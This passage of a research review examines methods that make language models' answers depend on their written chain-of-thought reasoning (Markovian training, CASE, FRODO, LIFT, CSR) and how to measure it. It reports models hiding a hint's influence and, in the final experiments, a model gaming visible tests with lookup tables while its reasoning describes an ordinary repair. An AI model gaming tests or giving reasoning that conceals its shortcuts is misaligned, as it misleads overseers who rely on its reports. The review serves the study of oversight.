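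The length cap ranges from 50 tokens for school science to 150 for long sums and exam questions. Its purpose is clearest in a side task, where the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes at most 50 tokens, and predicts the article's next 100 from what it wrote. The cap stops it from writing out the whole continuation, but a short answer to a sum or exam question, such as "80", fits under any cap. For these questions, Viteri and colleagues argue that the model can't reliably work out the answer while it reads the question, so it has to use the text for working. That is plausible for a long sum, but less so for exam questions, which the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered almost as well without written reasoning in Kurtulush's experiment. On such questions, the model could choose an answer first and then write it down.

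A penalty also discourages the model from drifting from ordinary text. The penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions while writing and those of the frozen copy. A private code, such as an odd spelling that stands for 80, would reduce the model's reward because the frozen copy assigns it a low probability, but writing "The answer is 80" would barely reduce it.

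### What hiding the question costs in accuracy

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second Llama-3.1-8B in the same way but left the question visible while it answered. SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic word problems, and the long sums have fifteen numbers each.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
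| ARC Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Long sums | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Text-only training lowers the average score by 3.6 points, but nearly all of the drop comes from MMLU and GSM8K. On the other three tasks, the two models are within 1.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop may be largest on MMLU because the written reasoning has to include whatever the answer needs from the question and its options. The size of the drop also depends on the version of text-only training. Other versions reached 62.2% on GSM8K and 62.8% on MMLU, though no single version did both.

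The gains over the untrained model mean less, because much of the improvement must come from learning to start the working at once and fit it within 150 tokens, which the model with the visible question learned too. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In one sample, it used all 150 tokens explaining how to add a list of numbers without adding them. Training also doesn't always succeed. Qwen3-4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the long sums.

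### Masking the question instead of removing it

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) leaves the question in place but stops the answer from drawing on it directly. The model writes its reasoning as usual, with access to the question. A transformer's attention gives each earlier position a weight. *CASE* sets the attention score between every answer token and every question token to $-\infty$ in all layers, which makes the weight zero. The answer tokens can still attend to the reasoning. They can also attend to the answer options on multiple-choice tasks and to a fifth of the question on true-or-false tasks, because the model needs access to what it is judging.

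Before applying the mask, they fine-tune the model on four sets of examples, with reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In the running sum, the sets would look like this:

| Set | Question | Reasoning | Answer | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17 + 25 + 38 | 17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 = 80 | 80 | Reasoning and answer |
| Altered reasoning | 17 + 25 + 38 | 17 + 25 = 52, 52 + 38 = 90 | 90 | Answer only |
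| Misleading question | The sum, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is 90" | 17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 = 80 | 80 | Answer only |
| Empty question | None | 17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 = 80 | 80 | Answer only |

The standard and altered sets pair the same question with different answers, so a model that ignored the reasoning would get at least one answer wrong. Training only on the answer lets the model learn to give the answer that faulty reasoning implies without learning to write faulty reasoning.

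Wang and colleagues combine four measures into one score,

$$G = \sqrt[4]{F \times E \times I \times (1 - D)}.$$

$F$ is the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning, and $E$ is the early-answering score. $I$, the indirect effect, is the share that change when an argument for a different answer replaces the reasoning. $D$, the direct effect, is the share that change when a different question replaces the original and the reasoning stays. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy:

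| Version | Accuracy | $F$ | $E$ | $I$ | $D$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no mask | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

The mask alone produces 96% of the total rise in $G$. The untrained model already followed an argument for a different answer 96% of the time, but it changed its answer only 4% of the time when dots replaced the argument. Evidently it could already read its reasoning but didn't need it until the mask was applied.

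The training does more for accuracy. On the same questions, the mask alone lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 85.6% to 80.8%, and adding the training raised it to 87.4%. Without the mask, the training's effect on use was mixed. It lowered the direct effect for Llama, as the table shows, but for Qwen3-8B it also cut $F$ from 0.542 to 0.044 and $G$ from 0.279 to 0.189.

### Words alone, or words and the states behind them

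Markovian training and CASE both hide the question when the model answers. In Markovian training, the model rereads its reasoning in a fresh run, so it computes the answer from the words alone. With CASE's mask, however, the answer draws on internal states the model computed while writing, when every position in the reasoning could attend to the question. The state at the token "42" may therefore also contain the 38, the 80 or the professor's 90.

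With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the words, $y$ for the answer and $h$ for the states at the reasoning positions, the guarantees are

$$\text{text only: } P(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid z), \qquad \text{mask: } P(y \mid x, h) = P(y \mid h).$$

Wang and colleagues state that the mask doesn't remove what the states already contain. This matters to an overseer, who can read the written reasoning $z$ but not the states $h$. If the written reasoning were only "Let me think about this carefully", a model limited to those words could only guess the answer, but a masked model might answer 80 because the states at those six words had carried the answer over.

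On ARC-Easy, little seems to have leaked this way. With training and the mask together, replacing the question changed only 0.2% of Llama's answers. On StrategyQA, however, the direct effect was larger with full CASE than in the untrained model for Llama (0.480 versus 0.382) and Qwen3-8B (0.366 versus 0.198), though smaller for the DeepSeek model (0.178 versus 0.224). Wang and colleagues also tested the trained Llama with masks that covered different amounts of the question.

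| Share of the question masked | Accuracy | $F$ | $I$ | $D$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8% | 0.326 | 0.992 | 0.226 | 0.486 |
| 40% | 73.8% | 0.738 | 0.940 | 0.244 | 0.692 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 0.930 | 0.834 | 0.480 | 0.723 |
| 100% | 71.4% | 0.950 | 0.746 | 0.650 | 0.654 |

In the last row, the answer can't attend to any of the question, yet a different question changed 65% of the answers. If the question had no influence, both answers would come from the same distribution. A model that is right 71.4% of the time would then give the same answer both times in at least $0.714^2$, or 51%, of cases, so chance would change at most 49% of the answers. Information about the question must have reached the answer through positions that the mask left open, probably the reasoning positions.

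The question can legitimately have a direct effect on the answer here. If the reasoning gives two dates, they could support "no" when the question is whether Aristotle used a laptop, and "yes" when the question is different. This explains why changing the question can matter, but not why it mattered more as the mask covered more of the statement. Wang and colleagues suggest that hiding too much of the statement makes the judgement hard to keep stable.

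This does not show in the composite score $G$. Between no mask and the 80% mask, Llama's answers followed altered reasoning less and an altered question more, yet $G$ rose from 0.486 to 0.723 because $F$ and $E$ went up. $F$ is also hard to interpret on true-or-false questions, where a guess matches the earlier answer about half the time. For Qwen3-8B, $F$ reached 0.998, so the dots probably stopped the model from giving a usable answer.

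Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question, as Markovian training does, on the Llama they had trained with CASE. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was 93.8%, only 0.6 points lower than with the mask, so the written reasoning and the answer options were nearly always enough. But $G$ fell to 0.374, and they conclude that the mask works better. Two of the figures behind that score are puzzling. Replacing the question still changed 20.2% of the answers, though the deleted question can't have affected them directly. The answer options may have changed along with the question, or the answers may have varied by chance. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 37.4% of the answers, though the model should then have had only the answer options to work from. Without an explanation for these figures, the lower score is weak evidence against deletion.

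### Sensitivity that comes from hiding the question

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the models used their written reasoning by damaging it in five ways: deleting tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, cutting the beginning, and cutting the end. They damaged between 20% and 100% of the text. They compared the text-only model, which could not see the question when answering, to a model that could see it in both training and testing. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the text-only model lost than the other model.

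| Task | All five kinds of damage | Digits replaced | Beginning cut | End cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 25.0 | −0.4 | 43.9 | 6.9 |
| SVAMP | 11.2 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | 5.3 | −1.3 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 4.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| Long sums | −1.5 | −4.3 | −1.6 | 0.1 |

On the Wikipedia task, the gap in log-probability grew from 0.24 nats with a fifth of the text damaged to 0.98 with all of it damaged. Viteri and colleagues take the positive gaps to mean that text-only training makes a model rely more on its reasoning. But part of each gap comes from the set-up. Deleting the whole text leaves the text-only model with nothing, while the other model still has the question. Any model, however it was trained, would lose more if it couldn't also see the question.

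Of these edits, replacing digits is the most like changing 42 to 52. It affects the two models almost equally, except on SVAMP, where the gap is 8.1 points. On GSM8K, the model that could see the question lost slightly more accuracy than the text-only model, so it apparently relied on the numbers in its working just as much. The text-only model did worse mainly when words were missing or garbled, which is when looking back at the question helps most.

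On the long sums, the text-only model was slightly less sensitive overall to changes in its working. Both models got about 98% right with their working intact, and both lost about half of their correct answers when a fifth of the characters changed. Viteri and colleagues suggest that a model that sees the intact question may struggle to reconcile it with garbled working. A simpler explanation is that neither model could add fifteen numbers without its working, so seeing the question didn't help. Jia and Mu likewise found that models depend more on their reasoning as a task gets harder for them. On tasks such as following a long list of swaps, He and colleagues prove that accuracy depends entirely on the written steps however the model was trained, so hiding the question during training can't make the answer more dependent on them.

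A fair comparison would test the trained and untrained models both with the question visible and with it hidden. Viteri and colleagues report two of those four results, while Wang and colleagues report all four for Llama on ARC-Easy. In Wang and colleagues' results, training adds 0.052 to $G$ with the question visible and 0.019 with it hidden. Hiding the question adds 0.462 without the training and 0.429 with it. By this measure, nearly all of the gain comes from hiding the question during the test rather than from training.

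CASE's results on new kinds of question need the same correction. After training on StrategyQA, Llama scored 0.614 on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.165 for the untrained model. But the untrained model scored 0.627 with the mask, so the mask accounts for Llama's whole improvement. Training did help the other two models, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 0.580 with the mask alone to 0.626, and the DeepSeek model's from 0.647 to 0.696. Wang and colleagues also report that CASE beats the strongest rival method by 37% on average, but the rivals had no mask. Testing them with one would show how much of that lead comes from the training.

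The most useful missing result for Markovian training is how the text-only model behaves when it gets the question back. Suppose someone changes 42 to 52 in the model's working and shows it the sum again. If it answers 90 more often than the model trained with the question visible, the training has taught it a habit of following its text. If it goes back to 80, it followed the text only because it had nothing else to work from. Some methods, such as FRODO and masks that trainers apply only during the training update, are designed to train this habit directly.

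If an overseer can keep the question hidden whenever the model answers, it may not matter whether the model has a habit of using its written reasoning. The answer then depends on that reasoning even without training.

### Enough for the answer, but not a record of how the model got it

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint ensures the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, but not that it mirrors the model's internal computation. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and write suitable reasoning afterwards. They consider this unlikely in practice because of the length cap and the penalty for unusual text. But neither makes it hard to state the answer in an ordinary sentence, and the model does so. In one sample it works through fourteen additions correctly, then writes "The answer is 761". In another it ends a problem about two frogs by saying that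 the larger one weighs 108 more pounds. The model very probably needed to write out the additions, but on an easier question it could find the answer first and rationalise it afterwards.

The ARC Challenge results give some reason to suspect that the text opened with the answer and argued for it afterwards. Cutting the beginning of the text lowered the text-only model's score by 43.9 points more than the other model's, while cutting the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. But the text may instead have opened by repeating the parts of the question that the model would need later, which would be harmless. Reading a sample of the texts would show which it did.

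Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's GSM8K reasoning to other models. As Llama's training went on, its reasoning made the correct answer more probable for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that is unlikely to decipher a hidden code. This is good evidence that the reasoning is in ordinary language. It is weaker evidence that the steps help, because GPT-2 can copy the answer from a sentence that states it. Deleting the stated answer first, as Yu and colleagues did in their sufficiency test, would show whether the steps help without it.

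None of these methods controls what influences the reasoning while the model writes it. If a professor's suggestion leads the model to write "17 + 25 = 52, 52 + 38 = 90", a text-only reader, a masked model and a program will all give 90 as the answer. CASE's misleading questions don't prevent this, because the reasoning in that set was copied from examples without the professor, and the model learns only the answer that follows it. The model therefore practises ignoring the professor only when answering, not when writing the reasoning. Answering subquestions in separate contexts offers some protection, but the model still sees the professor's suggestion when it chooses the subquestions.

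## Can a model learn to follow its reasoning while it still sees the question?

Hiding the question forces the model to answer from its written reasoning, but only while the question stays hidden. In ordinary use the model sees both, so it will follow its reasoning only if training has taught it to. Some researchers try to teach this by altering the reasoning so that it leads to a different answer than the question does. Others keep the examples and the reward unchanged and restrict what the model can learn from them.

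### Why examples of good reasoning aren't enough

The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on reasoning it seemed to use. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled ten pieces of reasoning per question, scored each by early answering, and trained on the highest-scoring ones. They also tried putting high-scoring reasoning in the prompt as examples, and shifting the activity of the attention heads that best predicted the score. Fine-tuning and prompting brought marginal gains that didn't carry over to other sets of questions. Shifting the attention heads' activity achieved even less.

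This is likely because the question, reasoning and answer all agree in a selected example, as they do in any correct worked sum. Training therefore doesn't favour a model that reads the reasoning over one that recomputes everything from the question. Early answering also gives high scores to reasoning that reaches its answer late, and a model can learn to write such reasoning without learning to use it.

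### One question, two workings, two answers

We can tell the two models apart by altering the reasoning. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) first measured how much existing models used their reasoning, then trained smaller models to use it more. They measured this in twelve models by swapping the question and the reasoning separately, as in the mediation analysis described earlier. GPT-4 wrote the altered questions and all the reasoning. The table shows how many points of accuracy six of the models lost after each swap.

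| Model | StrategyQA, reasoning swapped | StrategyQA, question swapped | GSM8K, reasoning swapped | GSM8K, question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 26.6 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 5.2 |
| ChatGPT | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 26.1 | 27.3 | 62.6 | 14.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

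Paul and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages models from using their reasoning. Their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fit this, as do those for ChatGPT on StrategyQA and on a third task, about cause and effect. ChatGPT's results on GSM8K do not. Neither do those of Stable Vicuna-13B, which they put in the same group and which lost 45.1 points on GSM8K when they swapped the reasoning but 2.4 when they swapped the question. The task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of training.

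Repairs and initial accuracy can both affect this measure. When GPT-4 worked from its own reasoning, a swap lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by only 21 points, compared with 56 for ChatGPT, partly because GPT-4 rejected the altered steps and wrote correct ones. For Llama-3-70B, the loss shrank from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step problems, although other studies found that models depend more on their reasoning when problems are harder. If the model solved fewer of the longer problems to begin with, it had less accuracy to lose, so its loss would shrink even if it used the text just as much.

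The training method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first writes the reasoning. It learns by direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one. Here the preferred texts are correct reasoning from GPT-3, and the rejected ones are irrelevant or lead to a different answer. The second model receives the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. With $x$ for the question, $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the correct and altered reasoning, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the answers they imply, its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

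$$-\log P(y^+ \mid x, r^+), \qquad -\log P(y^- \mid x, r^-), \qquad \max\big(0,\; 1 - [\,h(x,r^+,y^+) - h(x,r^-,y^+)\,]\big).$$

The first term teaches the model to answer 80 after "17 + 25 = 42", and the second to answer 90 after "17 + 25 = 52". In the third, $h$ is the model's raw score for an answer, and the correct answer must score at least 1 higher after the correct reasoning than after the altered reasoning. (Paul and colleagues print a plus sign before the difference, presumably a misprint, since it would penalise the gap they want to widen.) CASE later used the same kind of pair, in which a model that ignores the reasoning can't get both answers right.

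FRODO made T5-large (770 million parameters) 4.7 to 5.7 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning did, across four sets of questions. To test whether the model used the reasoning, Paul and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter version altered reasoning and measured how much its accuracy fell.

| Set of questions | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy lost with altered reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
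| StrategyQA | Ordinary | 65.1% | 32.2 points |
| StrategyQA | FRODO | 82.1% | 39.9 points |
| QuaRel (how quantities such as speed and friction relate) | Ordinary | 84.2% | 29.2 points |
| QuaRel | FRODO | 93.5% | 31.2 points |

The FRODO models' larger losses may not mean that they used the reasoning more, because they also had more accuracy to lose. As a share of accuracy, both models lost about 49% on StrategyQA, and on QuaRel the loss was 35% with ordinary training and 33% with FRODO. This comparison is rough, because the accuracies were measured with the models' own reasoning and the losses with reasoning by GPT-4, but it gives little evidence that FRODO made the answers depend more on the text. Removing the second term of the training loss reduced the drops in accuracy to 34.6 and 28.7 points, so training on altered reasoning had some effect. Some of that effect may be copying, because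 on multiple-choice questions the reasoning often states the answer, and Paul and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to repeat it.

### Scoring each step before training on it

FRODO needs a larger model to write the altered reasoning. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, let the model itself do most of this work:

1. The model answers a question $q$ with reasoning $r$ and answer $a$.
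2. For each step, a program searches about 350,000 facts and sums for a replacement on a similar subject but with unrelated content. The model rewords the replacement to match the style of the original step.
3. The model continues from the replaced step, which gives a new text $r^{(i)}$.
4. The step's score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer,

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)}).$$

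In the running sum, "17 + 25 = 42" might become "105 + 106 = 211", and the model might continue with "211 + 38 = 249". If the probability of 80 falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the score is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

Training uses only texts with scores between 0.5 and 8. The model had usually ignored or corrected the replacement in texts that scored lower, and texts that scored higher were usually incoherent. The model learns only from what follows the replaced step, so it doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

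Swaroop and colleagues then add the correct answer to the higher-scoring texts, so the model practises continuing from 211 to 249 and then answering 80. The added answer teaches it to disregard the text that the continuation teaches it to follow. Without the added answers, Qwen3-8B's average score on GSM8K rose from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%. They present this as a trade-off that users can adjust. Some of the trade-off may come from training examples that contradict themselves, since FRODO pairs altered reasoning with the answer it implies and gained accuracy.

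The next table compares LIFT with copies of the same models that Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned for accuracy alone. The second figure in each cell is for LIFT.

| Model | Score, GSM8K | Score, StrategyQA | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 0.72 | 50% / 41% | 77% / 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 / 1.33 | 0.09 / 0.45 | 90% / 87% | 87% / 91% |
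| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 / 1.12 | 0.03 / 0.58 | 90% / 90% | 87% / 86% |

The scores rose in every case. The largest relative increase was more than 1,700%, for Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA, but that score started near zero. After training, replacing a step typically made that model's original answer about 1.8 times less likely, so the original answer would often still be the most likely one. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than the error margins they give.

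The comparison models had learned from 3,000 examples that contained only final answers. This may have taught them to answer without using their reasoning, in which case LIFT's lead partly reflects a decline in those models. An irrelevant fact also doesn't imply any particular answer, so a drop in the probability of 80 can mean that the model followed the new step or that the step confused it. However, LIFT improved two measures that it didn't train on. One replaces a step and leaves the later steps unchanged, and Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The other is a version of early answering, on which the same model's score rose from 2.54 to 3.87. Early answering plants no false text, so this gain can't come from learning to react to planted facts.

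### Penalising an answer that survives a broken step

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, build the alteration into every training step. Later work calls their method causal consistency regularisation, or CSR. The model writes reasoning $T$ for a question $X$. A separately trained editor then changes an operator, for example a plus to a minus, to give $T'$, and a checker confirms that the original reasoning was valid and the altered version isn't. With $Y$ for the answer, the loss is

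$$-\log P(Y_{\text{true}} \mid T, X) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big[\,p(Y \mid T, X)\,\big\|\,p(Y \mid T', X)\,\big].$$

The first term rewards the correct answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the model for changing its probabilities when the reasoning is broken.

Akter and colleagues measured how often an edit changed an answer that had been correct. Their main results are for Llama-2-13B.

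| Training | GSM8K | HotpotQA (combining facts) | ProofWriter (logical deduction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.4% | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Reward for correct steps | 52.3% | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| CSR | 85.1% | 84.6% | 82.3% |

Accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. When the reasoning was edited in ways that training hadn't included, 64% to 76% of answers still changed. A model that had only learned to react to one familiar swap would have changed fewer.

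It is less clear that the changed answers come from the written results. In one example from Akter and colleagues, an edited line reads "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answers 12, and the CSR model answers 28. The CSR model used the numbers and the operator but recomputed the result. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that the CSR model depends on its reasoning, but a model that used the written result would answer 12, and the loss would penalise it. An overseer who wants each written result to feed the next step would prefer that model. The loss also doesn't specify a new answer, so a model could satisfy it by noticing that the line is wrong and giving any answer other than 12.

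There is reason for some caution about these figures. Llama-2-13B reaches 81.3% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, which is surprisingly high, since Kurtulush measured 74% for the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Akter and colleagues also give the gain on HotpotQA as 60.6 points in one place and 59.5 in another, and they claim effect sizes above 2.0 in every domain but report 1.89 for medical questions. Repeating the experiment independently would be more useful here than testing on another set of questions.

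### Rewarding the model when a missing step changes its answer

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) start by removing one sentence at a time from finished reasoning. On GSM8K, a removal changed the answer of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 87.5% of the time, but changed GPT-5.4's answer only 8.8% of the time. They attribute such differences to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But their argument is partly circular. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the reasoning version of Grok-4, and they classed it as a model without such training because of how it behaved in their tests.

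They propose using the test as a reward. During reinforcement learning, a program removes a random step, and the model gets a reward if its answer changes and a penalty if it doesn't. Yu and colleagues tried a similar reward for causal importance, but theirs cuts the text short instead of removing a single step. The proposed reward also discourages useful redundancy. A model that restates its 42 or checks its addition would lose reward, because removing either copy would leave its answer unchanged.

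A second version sets a floor on the average effect of removing a step. With $z$ for the full reasoning and $z_{-i}$ for the reasoning without step $i$, that effect is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid x, z)\,\big\|\,P(y \mid x, z_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

Basu and Chakraborty trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 200 GSM8K problems with five methods. FRODO wasn't among them.

| Method | Average reward | Hours of training |
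|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | −0.343 | 1.5 |
| CSR | −0.343 | 6.9 |
| FARL, which also makes the model unlearn memorised answers | −0.331 | 4.5 |
| Reward for necessary steps | −0.141 | 4.8 |
| The same with a floor on $V$ | −0.129 | 5.2 |

The table doesn't support Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that training can directly increase how much each step matters. They describe the average reward as a measure of task performance, which wouldn't show whether the model used its steps. If the average instead includes the bonus for changed answers, the methods were rewarded differently and their averages can't be compared. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they still need to run their own removal test on the trained models.

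The only figure that measures use, however, suggests that the model hardly used its reasoning. During training, $V$ stayed at 0.0000035, so removing a step barely changed the answer. The floor on $V$ was −0.05, but $V$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and can't be negative, so training could never have breached it. The poor result for CSR isn't a fair test of that method either, because Basu and Chakraborty removed whole steps, whereas Akter and colleagues change operators.

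### Changing what the model learns from a correct answer

Jia and colleagues change only the update in ordinary outcome-reward training, leaving the reasoning and the reward as they are. An update that makes the answer 80 more probable can strengthen the influence of the question on the answer, the influence of the reasoning, or both. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of steering the update towards the reasoning.

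The update mask is much the same as the mask in CASE. It prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question, but only during the update. The model still sees the question when it writes a response.

The gradient mask leaves the calculation unchanged and blocks only the learning signal that would pass back through the attention links from the answer to the question. It replaces each attention score $z$ on those links with $\text{sg}(z)$, where sg ("stop gradient") marks a value that training treats as fixed. The answer can still draw on the question, but training can't directly strengthen the links it uses to do so.

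The reasoning-only gradient lets the model learn only from what happens at the reasoning positions. For a layer with input $X$, weights $W$ and bias $b$, and a mask $m$ that is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere,

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \big(X \odot (1 - m)\big)\,\text{sg}(W) + b.$$

The two parts add up to the layer's usual output, so the split doesn't change what the model computes. But the learning signal reaches the weights only through the first part.

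The last method, FACT, disturbs the model's internal representation of the question. It finds the small shift that raises the training loss fastest,

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}),$$

adds it to the representation, and runs the update under that disturbance. An answer that relies on fine details of the question becomes less reliable, so the model has a reason to rely on its reasoning.

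All four methods leave open the leak described for CASE, through the model's internal states at the reasoning positions.

### Measuring where the answer comes from

To test whether these changes work, Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency, completeness and necessity. For sufficiency they use $H_q(A \mid C)$, the uncertainty left in a separate model $q$'s prediction of the answer $A$ when it is given only the reasoning $C$, so a lower value is better.

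They measure completeness and necessity in two ways. One hides either the prompt $P$ or the reasoning $C$ from the answer and records how far the model's probabilities $p$ move:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big).$$

KL-DE is large when hiding the question changes the model's answer a lot, which suggests that the question influences the answer directly and not only through the reasoning. KL-Nec is large when hiding the reasoning changes the answer a lot, which suggests that the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer.

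The other way uses gradients. For each token $t$, let $g_t$ be how strongly a tiny change to that token's internal representation would affect the loss on the answer. Then

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}.$$

These are the shares of the answer's total sensitivity that fall on the question and on the reasoning.

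Jia and colleagues checked the measures on the two models from their hint test, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints far more often, so they expected every measure to favour it. Sufficiency and the gradient measures did, but KL-Nec ranked the models in the opposite order, by a statistically significant margin. KL-DE was too sensitive to a model's exact level of certainty when the model was almost certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures.

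This is weak support for them. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still produce the expected order half the time. The check also assumes that a model which mentions hints more often depends more on its reasoning, which can be false. A model that openly follows the professor's guess could do so just as well with its reasoning hidden, because the guess is still in the prompt. Its KL-Nec would correctly be low.

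The gradient shares also depend on length, because they add up sensitivity over tokens. Suppose every token matters equally and the answer's tokens are too few to affect the result. With a 50-token question, Grad-Nec is 75% for 150 tokens of reasoning and 90% for 450, although no token has become more important. So a training method that led a model to write longer reasoning could seem to make it use its reasoning more.

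### Hints that are usually right

In the first experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B on multiplication and division problems with a professor's guess attached. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying it.

Ordinary training took the model to about that level. The model copied wrong guesses increasingly often during this training, but its reasoning seldom contained the guess. All four changes to the update made the guess appear in the reasoning much more often, and most left overall accuracy near 75%. The reasoning-only gradient also gave substantially higher accuracy on problems with a wrong guess, so it reduced the copying as well as exposing it.

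The count of mentions is loose because it includes any text that contains the guessed number. When the guess is right, it therefore counts honest working that ends in the correct answer, so some of the increase could come from models writing out their answers more often.

A further test is more convincing. Jia and colleagues changed the guessed number, either in the question or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change moved the answer's probabilities. With $K_C$ for the shift from changing the reasoning and $K_P$ for the shift from changing the question, they report

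$$\frac{K_C - K_P}{K_C + K_P}.$$

The edits flipped the number's sign, doubled it, or replaced it with a random one. The value is 1 if only the reasoning matters and −1 if only the question does. Under ordinary training, the value became increasingly negative. With the two masks and the reasoning-only gradient, it stayed near or above zero. FACT improved it less consistently.

The model could see the question throughout this test, so hiding the question can't explain the difference. Viteri and colleagues' results for Markovian training don't include this comparison. The test is fairly good evidence that changing the update can teach a one-billion-parameter model the habit of following its written reasoning. But a value near zero means only that the question and the reasoning influence the answer about equally. The changed number may also have been in the last line of the reasoning, in which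 case the model could have copied its answer from there without using the earlier steps.

### Programs that only pass the visible tests

In the second experiment, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs. The prompt included some test cases, and the reward depended only on passing those. The model could earn the reward by fixing the program or by writing a lookup table that returned the expected output for each visible test.

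None of the four changes stopped the model from gaming the tests. Under every method, it soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became more common as training went on. In the example Jia and colleagues print, the prompt told the model not to use a lookup table.

The methods did differ in what the reasoning contained. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the model wrote about empty inputs and other routine bugs, and the table almost never appeared before the answer. The table appeared in the reasoning much more often with the update mask, FACT and the reasoning-only gradient, and most consistently with the last of these. Grading by a language model showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment with Gemma3-12B.

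Jia and colleagues don't explain why the gradient mask failed here, though it had worked on arithmetic. One possibility is that the model can already copy test cases from the prompt. The gradient mask leaves that ability intact, and the model can learn to write lookup tables without strengthening the links that the mask protects. The update mask hides the test cases from the answer during the update, so the model can't learn to copy them from the prompt.

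The reasoning became more revealing, but the model still didn't admit to taking a shortcut. In the printed example, it describes an ordinary repair and then writes out the lookup table as its corrected version. An overseer would find the same table in the final program, so seeing it in the reasoning adds little in this task. It would help more in a task where the answer alone doesn't reveal the shortcut.

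### Wrong hints that appear only after training

The third experiment tests transfer. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. They compared only ordinary training and the reasoning-only gradient, because the two masks required too much compute for such long responses.

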